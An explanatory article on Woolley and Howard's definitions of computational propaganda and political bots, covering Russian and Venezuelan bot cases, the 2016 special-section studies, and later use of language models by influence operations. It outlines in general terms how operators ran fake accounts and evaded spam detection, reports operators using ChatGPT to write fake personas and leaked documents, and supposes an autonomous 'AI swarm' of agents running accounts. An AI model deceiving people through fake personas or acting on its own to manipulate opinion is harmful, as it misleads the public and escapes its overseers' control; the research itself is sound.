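# Woolley and Howard's early definitions of computational propaganda and political bots

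## What political bots were, and how the research project began

Computational propaganda is a term for the manipulation of public opinion over social media using automated software and large amounts of data about people. Samuel Woolley, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and Philip Howard, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, brought the term into communication research. *Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents* (Woolley and Howard, 2016) introduced a special section of the *International Journal of Communication* and defined both "computational propaganda" and "political bot". A political bot was, roughly, a social media program that imitates people to sway opinion.

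Computer scientists had studied such programs before, mostly as a kind of spam, and system administrators simply shut the accounts down. Woolley and Howard instead saw the programs as a political matter, and thought social scientists should find out who built them, for whom, and how they affected public debate. Their vocabulary caught on, but other terms were also used. Woolley's later review of the research, *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, lists "information operations", "online astroturfing" and several other names for much the same thing.

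### Bots, sockpuppets and astroturf

A bot is a program that carries out tasks online automatically. Most bots work without addressing anyone, for example by indexing pages for search engines or watching financial databases for market trends. A social bot posts and interacts on social media, usually while appearing to be a person. The word "bot" can mean either the account or the program that runs it. Woolley traces the idea of the social bot to chat programs on ARPANET, the research network that preceded the public internet.

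Woolley and Howard wrote in 2016 that bots made up nearly half of all online traffic, but that share includes every crawler and scraper, so it is of little use for judging how common political bots were. They put the number of bot-driven Twitter accounts at about 30 million, citing a 2014 article that Woolley's later review cites for "as many as 20 million".

A botnet is a group of automated accounts, or of hijacked computers, under common control. A sockpuppet is a false identity that a person operates by hand, and a cyborg account is one that a person and a program run together. Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public support, and organisers can do it with bots, sockpuppets or paid crowds. An early example on Twitter was a pair of linked accounts, @PeaceKaren_25 and @HopeMarie_25, which Discover Magazine's *Follow the "Truthy" Tweets to Find Twitter's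 Political Spammers* described as fakes that created the illusion of a grassroots movement.

Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, complained that academics, journalists and policymakers used these terms almost interchangeably, and Woolley's own review gives "sock puppets" as another name for political bots. The difference matters for counting these accounts, because software that looks for automation will miss deceptive accounts run by people.

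### How one operator ran many accounts

In the mid-2010s, Twitter suited this work better than other platforms because it had a wide-open application programming interface (API), the connection that lets software read from and post to a platform.

An operator first needed accounts, and could either register them one by one, each with a working email address, or buy them in bulk from traders who had already registered them. Accounts with no picture were easy to spot (people called them "Twitter eggs", after the default profile image), so a careful operator disguised the accounts by adding names and photographs and having them follow one another.

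The next step was to connect the accounts to a program, which sent instructions directly to Twitter's API instead of using the website or phone app. The same program could post from a long list of accounts and read other people's posts, and it could run day and night on a rented cloud server. People who could not write code could use services such as Botize to automate tasks on their Twitter accounts.

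The bots' posts were often simple. Woolley described two designs to Frauenfelder in *The Rise of Computational Propaganda*. In one, the bot draws on phrases the programmer has written and adds a link to a news article. In the other, it only retweets, reposting other accounts' messages to its own followers; people built such accounts to sell to a bidder. Neither design requires the program to learn anything, but both let the operator post in large volumes. Frauenfelder gives the example of "Girl 4 Trump USA", an account that averaged 1,289 tweets a day and had sent 34,800 by the time Twitter deleted it.

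The operator also had to keep Twitter from detecting the bots. To catch spam, Twitter looked for duplicate posts, accounts that posted to many topics at once and sudden bursts of following. Thousands of logins from one internet address would also have exposed the bots, so some operators routed their logins through machines all over the world, including other people's infected computers. Better-disguised bots cost more. Woolley said that a crude bot army cost very little on Fiverr, a marketplace for small jobs, and would probably not last long. The best networks cost tens of thousands of dollars, partly because each persona had matching profiles on several platforms that people had to keep up to date.

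### Massachusetts, Russia and Syria

Four days before the January 2010 special election for a US Senate seat in Massachusetts, an anonymous source sent a burst of hostile tweets about the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley. According to Science News, the burst lasted 138 minutes and the claims eventually reached tens of thousands of people. Coakley lost, and nobody could tell whether the tweets had contributed. In *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes*, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2010) focused more on search engines, which had just begun to show new tweets on the first page of results. Someone searching for a candidate's name could now see a fabricated claim from an unknown account.

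The evidence from Russia is much fuller. After the December 2011 parliamentary election, protesters gathered in Moscow and discussed the result on Twitter under shared hashtags, labels that group posts by subject. Anyone can add a hashtag to a post, so enough junk posts can bury the conversation. In *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, Thomas, Grier and Paxson (2012) called this "message dilution" and reconstructed one such attack from registration and login records.

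They found 46,846 accounts that had posted to twenty election hashtags on 5 and 6 December, and classed 25,860 of them as bots. Twitter's spam detection had already suspended 24,203 of the bots, and the rest fitted the same patterns of naming and registration. The bots sent 440,793 tweets, about a third of what all 46,846 accounts posted over the two days, and at the peak they sent 1,846 a minute. Thomas and colleagues inferred that the bots had a single controller from the way they followed one another and the sameness of their messages, which went back to May. That controller had probably bought the accounts from a seller with close to a million in stock. Only 1 percent of the bots' logins came from Russia, compared with 56 percent of ordinary users' logins.

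It remained unknown who ordered the attack. Its reach was smaller than the raw numbers suggest, since most people used Twitter's default search, which ranked posts by relevance and returned 53 percent fewer bot tweets than the chronological version. Login records cannot show whether the flood discouraged anyone from protesting. Verkamp and Gupta's *Five Incidents, One Theme* later examined the Russian flood alongside four others from 2011 and 2012, two related to China, one to Syria and one to Mexico.

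Howard's European project grew out of his interest in a botnet that flooded hashtags such as #Syria and #Hama with pro-government posts during the Syrian uprising, according to *Computational Propaganda* (2015), the project description attached to his European grant agreement. He suspected programmers in the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker network that supported the regime. The evidence was thin, and a Syrian blogger whom Howard quoted reported a belief that intelligence agents ran the accounts, which would make them sockpuppets rather than bots. Howard still placed Syria among the earliest uses of bots to suppress conversation when he spoke to the National Endowment for Democracy for *Philip Howard on Computational Propaganda's Challenge to Democracy* (2017).

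In the same project description, Howard tabulated 17 cases from 2011 to 2014, most of them from news stories and blogs, and attributed 15 to governments. He called the table a casual sampling, but it shows that he expected to find states using bots during elections and security crises.

### The Venezuelan count

The team's own count in Venezuela gave a different result. In *Political Bots and the Manipulation of Public Opinion in Venezuela*, Forelle, Howard and colleagues (2015) examined whether bots were boosting the government's messages on Twitter. They collected all 11,796 tweets posted between 1 January and 31 May 2015 by six politicians active on the platform, four from the governing party (PSUV) and two from the opposition. For the most retweeted 15 percent, 1,721 tweets, they also recorded who had retweeted each one. Twitter released only the latest 100 retweets of any tweet, so they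 collected the data repeatedly over several days and ended up with 205,077 retweets.

Forelle and colleagues identified automated retweets by the application that had sent them, which Twitter recorded, rather than by each account's behaviour. They counted a retweet as automated if it came through a service built for automation, mainly Botize or Masterfollow. By that measure, about 2 percent of the retweets came from bots.

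| Politician | Affiliation | Retweets from bot services |
|---|---|---|
| Leopoldo López | Voluntad Popular (opposition) | 4.4% |
| Nicolás Maduro, the president | PSUV (government) | 2.0% |
| Luis López | PSUV (government) | 1.9% |
| Diosdado Cabello | PSUV (government) | 0.7% |
| Henrique Capriles | Democratic Unity (opposition) | 0.5% |
| Tareck El Aissami | PSUV (government) | 0.4% |

The paper is not consistent about these figures. Forelle and colleagues also put the overall share at "less than 5 percent" and "less than 10 percent", which are loose but harmless upper limits, but in one passage they give Leopoldo López almost 7 percent, which contradicts their own table. By either figure, the more radical wing of the opposition used bots most. Many of the accounts presented themselves as local branches of Voluntad Popular, and a smaller set posed as ordinary citizens and retweeted the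 same message at the same moment. The accounts mostly publicised leaders' appearances and meetings, and less often spread attacks and false stories.

Sorting by application is a rough method. It misses a bot that posts through an ordinary application, and it flags a real party office that used Botize to save time. Forelle and colleagues thought the local branch accounts were part of the party's own media strategy, and if the party did run them, it is not clear that anyone was deceived about who was speaking. The researchers also warned that the numbers might have been quite different during a campaign or a crisis. The study supports only the modest claim that automated services carried a small part of the traffic around six politicians in five fairly quiet months.

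### People and grants

Howard came to study bots through his research on digital campaigning and protest. In the project description, he cited his 2006 book, *New Media Campaigns and the Managed Citizen*, when he observed that scholars of astroturfing and scholars of opinion manipulation had been working separately. He had also tracked Tunisian blogs during the revolution of 2010–11 and found that by the time President Ben Ali resigned, a fifth of them were discussing his leadership. Howard reasoned that if a researcher could follow public anger that closely, a political actor might try to steer it.

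Howard, in *Computational Propaganda Project*, dates the start of the work to 2012 and Woolley's arrival to 2013. Woolley gave a slightly different version in *Sam Woolley*, a March 2018 interview for the American documentary series Frontline. He recalled noticing suspect accounts around the Obama campaign, on which he had worked, and taking the idea to Howard after starting his doctorate in 2013. Woolley managed the project and looked for people who built bots. It took months to reach the first ones, who led him to others. He also said the platforms never shared data with the team, which studied Twitter because that was where it could get data.

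The first large grant came from the US National Science Foundation, which funded "Computational Propaganda and the Production/Detection of Bots" at the University of Washington from 15 September 2014 to 31 August 2016. Grantome, a database of research awards, lists the amount as $218,825. The abstract, reproduced in CPS-VO's *EAGER*, emphasizes states, as Howard's table does. The investigators expected bots to appear in international crises and to serve "a government in trouble".

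The European Research Council then paid for a much bigger programme of interviews with bot makers, a database of incidents and work on detection. By then Howard had left Washington for posts at Princeton and at the Central European University in Budapest, and he joined Oxford in 2015. Howard's *Computational Propaganda* (2018) puts the award at €1,980,112 for five years from 1 July 2015. The last report in CORDIS's *Computational Propaganda*, the European Union's public record of the project, covers the period to the end of 2020.

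The early research came only partly from Oxford, though writers often call all of it "Oxford work". The 2016 introduction grew out of a workshop that the Oxford project supported, but Woolley listed the University of Washington as his affiliation. He also earned his doctorate there, with the dissertation *Manufacturing Consensus* (Woolley, 2018), and Howard chaired his committee.

### Where the term came from

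Woolley told Frontline that "computational propaganda" was a term he and Howard "came up with", and he has claimed that the team also coined "political bot". The documents are consistent with both claims but don't prove them. Howard's project description refers to "what the PI is calling 'computational propaganda'" (the PI, or principal investigator, is Howard). He must have written that part by the spring of 2014, because it treats the Syrian election that June as still to come. The American grant had the phrase in its title that September. The same project description cites a forthcoming chapter by Woolley and Howard with the term "political bot" in its title.

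So the team was using both terms at least two years before it published the 2016 definitions. Someone else may have put the words together earlier, and the claim to have coined them depends on Woolley's own account. Others had certainly studied the practice before then. Woolley acknowledged that computer scientists had worked on "online AstroTurfing" in 2010 and 2012.

The main publications of the founding years came out in this order:

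- **July 2015:** Forelle and colleagues released the Venezuelan study.
- **2016:** Woolley published a catalogue of reported bot cases. The special section followed later in the year, and Howard, Woolley and Bence Kollanyi counted automated tweeting around the US presidential election.
- **Mid-2017:** The Oxford team issued working papers on nine countries, which Laursen, in *How Bots Win Friends and Influence People*, reported while they were still awaiting peer review.
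- **December 2017:** Bolsover and Howard (2017), in *Computational Propaganda and Political Big Data*, called for a more critical research agenda.
- **2018:** Woolley and Howard (2018), in *Computational Propaganda*, collected country studies in a book and added "algorithms" to the 2016 definition.

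## How Woolley and Howard defined computational propaganda and political bots

In their 2016 introduction, Woolley and Howard defined social media, political bots, the Internet of things and computational propaganda. The first three are components of computational propaganda.

Woolley and Howard took their definition of "social media" from earlier work by Howard and Malcolm Parks. It covers the tools for producing and distributing content, the content itself, and the people, organisations and industries that produce and consume both. This is much wider than the everyday sense of a website or an app, and includes both a firm that sells bots and a voter who reads the bots' posts.

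Woolley and Howard define a political bot as a social media algorithm written to "learn from and mimic real people" in order to manipulate public opinion. Their examples are looser than this definition, since they include bots that raise a politician's follower count, which can work without posting anything or learning from anyone. The definition also makes every political bot manipulative, although Woolley and Howard list civic activists among the groups that use them.

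The Internet of things means networks of manufactured goods with a power supply, small sensors and an internet address. Howard had published a book on the subject the year before, which may explain why it is on the list. Its role is to supply data about people's behaviour, which political bots can then use. The evidence for this was thin. Woolley and Howard summarised nine articles from the special section, and none of the summaries describes anyone tracing data from a household device to a political message.

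In Woolley and Howard's definition, computational propaganda is an "assemblage of social media platforms, autonomous agents, and big data" whose purpose is to manipulate public opinion.

### What each part of the assemblage contributes

Platforms provide the audience and the search and ranking systems that determine which posts people see. If the definition left out platforms, it would cover automated phone calls and mass email. It would also leave out one reason the same bots can reach more or fewer people. During the Russian hashtag flood of 2011, for instance, Twitter's default search hid many of the bots' posts.

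Autonomous agents let a few people post as if they were a crowd. If the definition of computational propaganda didn't include these agents, it would cover ordinary targeted advertising and any office of paid commentators with access to voter data.

Big data is the hardest component to defend as a requirement. Woolley and Howard describe agents that use data about our behaviour to engage with us on political issues. Political spam doesn't need such data, and the best-documented early cases were political spam. Flooding the Moscow hashtags required a list of hashtags, not profiles of the protesters, and running the Venezuelan retweet accounts only required a list of politicians to retweet. Woolley and Howard still included Venezuela among the "clear-cut cases" in their 2018 book, so they can't have meant every component to be required, and their list makes more sense as a list of typical components.

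Computational propaganda differs from customer-service bots and weather alerts in its purpose, which is to manipulate public opinion. Woolley and Howard did not say what makes influence manipulative, and they did not require the messages to be false or the campaign to change anyone's mind.

"Assemblage" adds the idea that the parts have their effect in combination, since a bot without a platform reaches nobody. The word's drawback is that the definition names platforms, programs and data but not whoever ordered the campaign. It includes people only through the wide definition of social media. That is an odd gap for researchers who wanted to find out who built political bots and for whom.

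### Code, agency and soft determinism

Woolley and Howard borrowed their theory from science and technology studies, a field that examines how people and technologies shape each other. They wanted researchers to be open to locating agency "with material objects and code, not just people". This is easy to accept if it means only that code helps shape outcomes. Someone writes a bot, a platform ranks its posts, other users reply, and the result may be a conversation nobody planned. It doesn't follow that the code is to blame, and they do not clearly separate influence from blame in their introduction.

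Woolley and Howard called their view of causation "soft determinism". (Philosophers use the phrase differently, for a position on free will.) They asked only how a technology's capacities and constraints set boundaries for what people do, whereas a hard determinist would want proof that the technology caused a particular social effect.

Assenmacher and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Demystifying Social Bots*, although they were not testing the theory. They collected data on 45,018 public software projects related to social media bots, dating from 2008 to 2019. New projects for the messaging service Telegram rose sharply after it opened a bot platform in June 2015. New Twitter projects fell in the summer of 2018, when Twitter made it harder for developers to register. Bots and related services for sale seemed to follow the opposite pattern, with more on offer for the platforms that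 were harder to automate. So a platform's rules affected how people obtained bots, but restricting access did not stop bots from being sold.

Soft determinism suits a young field because researchers can describe how a technology was used without first proving how it affected voters. Without that proof, however, it cannot support strong claims about influence. Woolley and Howard still made such a claim when they argued that computational propaganda was becoming one of the most socially significant results of computer science.

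Woolley and Howard paired this theory with network ethnography, a method Howard had described in 2002. A researcher observes designers at work, examines the software they make, and then traces its effects on the people who use it. The method combines fieldwork with large-scale data analysis. Woolley and Howard expected such combinations to become standard and regression models to "take a backseat".

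Researchers had difficulty getting access to both the people producing computational propaganda and its output online. *Computational Propaganda Worldwide* (Woolley and Howard, 2017) lists the evidence behind nine country studies. The Russian study used 14 million tweets, but neither it nor the Ukrainian study had any interviews, and the Chinese study had two. The team had the least contact with the people producing the propaganda where governments were most likely to be involved. The law was also an obstacle. Woolley and Howard noted in 2016 that Christian Sandvig and other researchers were suing the US government over a computer-crime statute, because breaking a website's terms of service for research might count as a crime.

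### How autonomous were the agents?

In their 2016 introduction, Woolley and Howard define bots as "autonomous agents", but elsewhere in the text they describe them as "semiautomated", as proxies for political actors and as "scaffolding for human control". They also point out that the word "robot" comes from a Czech term for forced labour.

A bot can be both autonomous and under an operator's control if autonomy means only that the program runs without a person directing each step. The operator chooses the goal, and the bot keeps posting overnight. The Russian accounts of 2011 were autonomous in this sense, even though they probably all had the same controller.

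Woolley and Howard also wrote that bots could be unpredictable even to the people who built them. That fits chatbots such as Microsoft's Tay, which picked up racist language from Twitter users, but hardly fits an account that only retweets a chosen politician. The operator of such an account knows what it will post, though not how people or ranking systems will respond. Neither kind of bot chooses its own political aims, so "automated" would have been a safer word than "autonomous".

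Mixed accounts are harder to classify. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault describe political supporters in the 2017 British election who volunteered to let software run their real profiles some of the time. Such an account is automated and may mislead the people it contacts, but it does not imitate a person in the way a fake profile does. Gorwa and Guilbeault observed that nobody had settled how much automation makes a user a cyborg.

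### How the definition changed

By June 2017, Woolley and Howard had reworded their definition of computational propaganda, describing it as the use of "algorithms, automation, and human curation" to distribute misleading information on purpose over social media. This version appeared in *Computational Propaganda Worldwide* before their 2018 book, with which it is often associated. In both places they credited it to their 2016 work, although the 2016 introduction does not contain it.

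The country studies gave Woolley and Howard a reason to add human curation to their definition. The Taiwanese study found that propaganda from mainland China was heavily coordinated but not fully automated. On Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service, the team found opinion manipulation but no automation behind it. The Weibo case would not count as computational propaganda under the 2016 definition, which requires autonomous agents. Woolley and Howard now thought that the most powerful campaigns had "bots and trolls working together".

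Later that year, in *Computational Propaganda and Political Big Data*, Bolsover and Howard treated the 2016 definition as the technical half of the concept. For the social half, they used an older idea of propaganda as communication that deliberately misrepresents symbols, appeals to emotion and prejudice, and bypasses rational thought to achieve its creators' goal. On this view, computational propaganda is propaganda created or spread by computational means. They argued that a purely technical view helps the propagandists, the platforms and the firms that profit, because it makes the practice look neutral and inevitable.

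In their 2018 book, Woolley and Howard kept the assemblage as the technical definition and added "algorithms" to it, used the 2017 wording for the practice, and repeated the argument against a purely technical view. They also wrote that computational propaganda typically involves "one or more" of bots, fake accounts that need some human curation, and junk news, which suggests that a campaign can qualify without bots.

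Other Oxford publications defined computational propaganda more loosely. In *The Global Organization of Social Media Disinformation Campaigns*, Bradshaw and Howard described it as the use of automation, algorithms and big data analytics to "influence or deceive" users. The Oxford project's *2019 Global Inventory of Organised Social Media Manipulation* instead gave the aim as "to shape public life", which would include an honest campaign that used targeted adverts to get people to vote.

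These differences matter when the message is true. Some of the Venezuelan accounts posed as ordinary citizens and retweeted in unison. Suppose that accounts like these spread a correct notice of a rally:

| Version | Main requirement | Does the rally notice count? |
|---|---|---|
| Woolley and Howard, 2016 | Platforms, agents and data used to manipulate opinion | Yes, if big data is optional |
| Woolley and Howard, June 2017 | Misleading information | Only if the false identities count as misleading information |
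| Bolsover and Howard, 2017 (social half) | Misrepresented symbols, and an appeal to emotion over reason | Probably not |
| Woolley and Howard, 2018 | Gives both a technical and a practical definition | Yes on the first, doubtful on the second |
| Bradshaw and Howard | Influence or deception | Yes |
| Global inventory, 2019 | Shaping public life | Yes |

The 2016 version fits this case best. The notice is accurate about the rally but gives readers a false impression of how many people support it, which is the purpose of astroturfing. A researcher who started from "misleading information" might check the facts in the posts, find them accurate and miss the deception.

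### The figures for scale

Woolley and Howard supported their claim that bots had "invaded" political conversation with two numbers, and neither one measures political bots.

The first claim, that bots made up nearly 50 percent of online traffic, comes from Imperva's *2015 Bot Traffic Report* (2015). The security company classified more than 19 billion visits over 90 days to 35,000 websites that used its protection. People made 51.5 percent of the visits, up from 38.5 percent in 2013. What the company called "good bots", such as search-engine crawlers and programs that check whether a site is working, made 19.5 percent. The other 29 percent came from "bad bots", which included hacking tools and programs that overwhelm sites with traffic. Gorwa and Guilbeault were right that such figures do not describe social media accounts, but their description of the bots as programs for crawling, indexing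 and scraping doesn't fit this report well, because malicious bots made more of the visits than benign ones.

The second figure was about 30 million bot-driven Twitter accounts that "mimic human users", but the title of the article they cited, Quartz's *Twitter admits that as many as 23 million of its active users* (2014), gives 23 million. That number came from Twitter telling investors that up to about 8.5 percent of its 271 million monthly users contacted its servers automatically, without any visible action by a person. Some of these accounts might never have posted and only fetched tweets to display on a screen or in another app. Twitter also said that 11 percent of users, or about 30 million, reached it through other companies' apps. That figure could be the source of the mistake, but this is a guess.

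In their 2018 book, Woolley and Howard repeated the web-traffic figure and added that bots made up over a third of Twitter's users, without naming a source. In 2017, Onur Varol and colleagues had estimated that bots made up 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts. Assenmacher and colleagues cite this estimate with a warning about detection errors.

### Did political bots learn from people?

Many bots mimicked people, at least on the surface, with names, photographs and sometimes a believable daily pattern of activity, but there is much less evidence that they learned.

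Besides collecting public code, Assenmacher and colleagues examined what an ordinary person could buy around the time of the 2017 German election. They catalogued 1,102 items for sale on the open web and on the darknet, the part of the internet reached through anonymising software. Only 21 of them, or 2 percent, advertised "intelligent" functions. The three on the darknet were two tutorials on making chatbots and a service for posting random Instagram comments. Far more items promised likes, shares or followers.

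The public code was no more advanced. Only 134 of the 45,018 projects, or 0.3 percent, matched the researchers' search for terms related to artificial intelligence. The researchers read the files and found that 37 of the 134 had no code or only fragments, and 23 were for detecting bots. Of the 32 that concerned chat, 16 used neural networks that predicted the next word or character, and their samples did not make sense. Another 12 were more complex, but none of the text generators produced convincingly human writing.

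The search would have missed projects whose descriptions did not mention the technique they used, and intelligence agencies have no reason to publish their best software. But the results show what was available to a small campaign or a freelancer. Assenmacher and colleagues thought that paying people to run fake accounts was probably cheaper than developing intelligent bots, and that simple amplification may have been all the customers needed.

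Taken literally, "learn from and mimic" excludes most of the political bots that researchers had documented by 2016. Woolley and Howard's wording in their 2018 book is easier to defend. There, "coders and their automated software products" learn from and imitate legitimate users, so the programmer can do the learning.

### Language models and fake personas

Language models have since removed the technical obstacle, because they can write fluent posts in an invented person's voice and adapt them to a reply. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media content for fabricated personas, including Chinese immigrants and people supposedly based in the United States. The operators also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

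This is much closer to the 2016 definition than a bot that adds a link to a stock phrase. The mimicry is better, and the model has learned from people. But it learned from a huge body of writing before the operators chose a target, whereas Woolley and Howard imagined agents with data about the particular people they addressed. People also still ran the operation. A group of language-model agents that managed its own accounts, studied the responses and changed its approach without instructions (sometimes called an "AI swarm") would fit the definition almost completely.

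The two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) looked quite different. The Russian one ran a sham research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. But much of the organisation's published material seemed to be original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that the operators also used the chatbot to update their bosses. The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026).

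A chatbot that drafts a memo for a manager is not a political bot, and neither is an employee who has been deceived. The idea of an assemblage fits better, since each campaign depended on a combination of people, software and false fronts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly reports that, across its cases, operators typically combined AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used different models at different stages.

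*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defined OpenAI's term "covert influence operations" as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is responsible or what they want. This definition does not depend on automation, and it covers the false rally crowd, the Weibo commentators and the fake journalists. It omits the distinctive part of the 2016 concept, the focus on how software changes the scale of the work.

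The bot is still a sensible unit for measuring how much of a hashtag's traffic comes from software. Following the persona is more useful for a campaign like the Iranian one, because a person might write one article, a model might write the next, and a script might post the links to both. The account would then count as a "bot" on some days and not on others, but its false identity would stay the same.

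OpenAI's cases probably exaggerate the importance of people across all such campaigns. The company can observe what users do with its own products, and many of those users type requests into a chat window. Someone who wanted thousands of fully automated accounts could run a freely available model on private machines, where OpenAI would not see it.

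## What the studies in the 2016 special section found

Woolley and Howard issued a call for papers in December 2015 and received 30 submissions. They rejected five as off topic, reviewed the other 25, and chose 15 for a one-day workshop in Fukuoka, Japan, on 8 June 2016, just before the annual meeting of the International Communication Association. They also considered papers from the main conference. After further revision, nine contributions appeared in the special section alongside their introduction.

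Four of the nine papers presented new evidence, four dealt with ethics and regulation, and one reviewed the literature. None measured whether a bot had changed anyone's political opinions.

### An experiment during the 2015 British election

Murthy, Powell and colleagues (2016), in *Bots and Political Influence*, came closest to testing whether bots work. They had 12 student volunteers each open a new Twitter account under an invented name and tweet about three political broadcasts in March 2015: the last Prime Minister's Questions before the general election, the first leadership interviews of the campaign, and BBC Question Time.

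The team used MonsterSocial, a commercial program, to attach bots to half of the accounts. Every five minutes, the program tried to follow as many as 100 people who had used the broadcast's hashtag. It also retweeted posts automatically. The volunteers wrote their own tweets and did not know whether their accounts would have bots.

The bots had almost no effect. The results table covers nine of the 12 accounts, and none gained a retweet or mention, although each broadcast's hashtag drew between 63,000 and 99,000 tweets. The accounts with bots attracted slightly more followers, probably because some people follow back, but the most popular account in the table had only 12 followers.

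Murthy and colleagues had expected a significant difference, and attributed its absence to a lack of "capital", a term they took from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. The new accounts had no followers, so repeating their posts reached hardly anyone. The volunteers had not spent months joining in these conversations, and the researchers had little money and did not know which bots to buy. Hijacked accounts that already had followers might have done better, but using them would have been unethical and against Twitter's rules. The researchers end the paper worrying that "the most effective bots may be the ones we cannot study".

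This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. All the accounts were new, so there was no group with more money, skill or followers to compare them with. It is unclear how well the bots worked. The software was supposed to try to follow 100 people every five minutes, but none of the accounts in the table ended up following even 100 in total. The paper also describes the retweeting inconsistently. In the method section, the bots retweet anything with the hashtag, while in the discussion they retweet the volunteers' own posts. Only the second would have promoted the volunteers. Murthy and colleagues themselves called it "a very small experiment" and thought that more participants or better bots might have had more influence.

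In their introduction, Woolley and Howard took this null result to show that political bot campaigns need significant social, temporal and monetary capital to manipulate opinion. But no campaign in the experiment succeeded, and nobody measured opinions. Murthy and colleagues had already come close to this claim by writing that influence needs money, knowledge, time and social networks. They also wrote that bots "clearly" have political influence and cited Venezuela, although Forelle and colleagues had only counted retweets there and traced about 2 percent of them to bots.

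### Exposure, engagement and persuasion

A bot can put a post in front of people (exposure), get them to share or reply to it (engagement), or change what they think (persuasion). Murthy and colleagues measured engagement, and later researchers have studied all three.

Exposure can be large in total but fall mostly on a few people. In a 2023 study in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues examined about 1,500 Americans who used Twitter during the 2016 election. They measured exposure to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American personas. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. People ran many of the personas by hand, so the study is more about covert accounts than bots.

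Bots have sometimes drawn much more engagement than the British accounts did. Murthy and colleagues cite research on a Syrian botnet of 130 accounts that got real people to retweet its messages, though it gained significant influence only in the last third of its 35 weeks, when it was posting most. In a 2018 paper, also in *Nature Communications*, Chengcheng Shao and colleagues analysed 14 million tweets that linked to articles. They found that likely bots were especially active just after an article from a low-credibility site appeared, before it spread widely, and that people reshared what the bots had posted. But people can share a post without changing their minds, and many presumably agreed with it already.

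There is less evidence of persuasion. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. Christopher Bail and colleagues reported a similar result in 2020, after following 1,239 American Twitter users for a month in late 2017. Neither study was a randomised experiment, and neither can rule out small effects.

In an experiment published in 2018, Bail and colleagues had also paid Americans to spend a month following a bot that retweeted political messages from the other side. Republicans moved away from the bot's messages and became more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, by an amount that could have been chance. Paying participants also got them to notice the bot, whereas the British accounts had gone unnoticed.

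Language models are more persuasive, at least with people who are willing to talk to them. In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The participants knew they were talking to an AI. Researchers at the University of Zurich covertly posted AI-written comments under invented personas on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Their 2025 draft reported that these comments changed views several times as often as human comments usually did, but the researchers decided not to publish it after an outcry over the lack of consent.

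Automated text can therefore persuade people who are already paying attention. The panel studies of covert Twitter accounts found no persuasive effect, and a bot cannot persuade anyone if nobody notices it.

### Who wrote the bots

In *Where Do Bots Come From?*, Kollanyi (2016) studied the programmers who shared Twitter bot code on GitHub, a site where developers publish software in project folders called repositories. In April 2016, Kollanyi searched for repositories that mentioned "Twitter" and "bot", or "Twitterbot", in their name, description or introductory file. Removing duplicates left 4,106 repositories.

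Programmers published almost 100 bot repositories on GitHub in 2008 and 2009. The total reached 1,000 by 2013 and then quadrupled in about three years. Kollanyi called the growth exponential, but GitHub was also growing quickly over the same period. Searches also missed deleted repositories, so the counts for the early years may be too low.

Among the bot authors who gave a location, almost half were in the United States, and Japan came second. The authors were typically experienced programmers who had been on GitHub for two years before publishing a bot and had 29 repositories on average. Most of the bots were small side projects. Nearly 90 percent had a single author, and 37 percent received no updates after the first day. One school in San Francisco had published 37 bots written by its students, with the teacher's comments in the code.

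Kollanyi read the bots' descriptions and found that only 41, about 1 percent, referred directly to politics. A keyword search of the introductory files raised the number only to 50. Kollanyi's definition of "political bot" was much broader than the one in the introduction and covered any bot that dealt with elections, public data or political issues. One bot posted live results from the Montana legislative elections, and another tweeted waiting times at the border crossing between San Diego and Tijuana. "Donaldo Trumpilini" mixed Donald Trump's tweets with passages from Mussolini's autobiography.

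These numbers do not show that deceptive political bots were rare. People who build them have good reason not to publish the code, and Kollanyi thought most developers would not want their names on malicious software. Someone could also use a general-purpose bot for politics without changing its description. Kollanyi expected free code to bring a "democratization" by letting people without much skill or money use bots in politics. Murthy and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from their experiment. They can both be right, because free code makes a bot cheaper to run but does not give it an audience.

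### A bot that reported on the government

In *Keeping Ottawa Honest—One Tweet at a Time?*, Ford, Dubois and Puschmann (2016) studied @gccaedits, a bot that Nick Ruest, a Canadian university librarian, set up in July 2014. It had the clearest political consequences of any bot in the special section, and it did not pretend to be a person. At the time, Wikipedia publicly recorded the internet address of anyone who edited without logging in. The bot compared these addresses with a list of Canadian government addresses. When it found a match, it tweeted the names of the article and the government body, with a link to the change.

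By late April 2016 the bot had reported 24,106 edits. Ford and colleagues examined a random sample of 350 and found that more than 40 percent were simple corrections to spelling, grammar or formatting. Fewer than 10 percent were changes of more than a sentence. The most edited article was about a Canadian destroyer, HMCS Algonquin, and others near the top covered a satellite radio service, a Hanna-Barbera cartoon collection and a video game. None of the 15 most edited articles was about a politician or a scandal.

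The researchers then read 19 press articles that mentioned the bot. Journalists had mostly picked out edits that they could present as censorship, vandalism or a waste of time. One edit changed the military police's motto from "Securitas" to "Harassates", and another reclassified the Caramilk from a "chocolate bar" to a "candy bar". Only one article observed that a government edit might be innocent. Amanda Clarke, a Canadian public policy professor, later made a similar criticism in *The impact and ethics of Twitter Wikiedit bots* (2019), writing that the press had based its conclusions on only a cursory scan of the edits.

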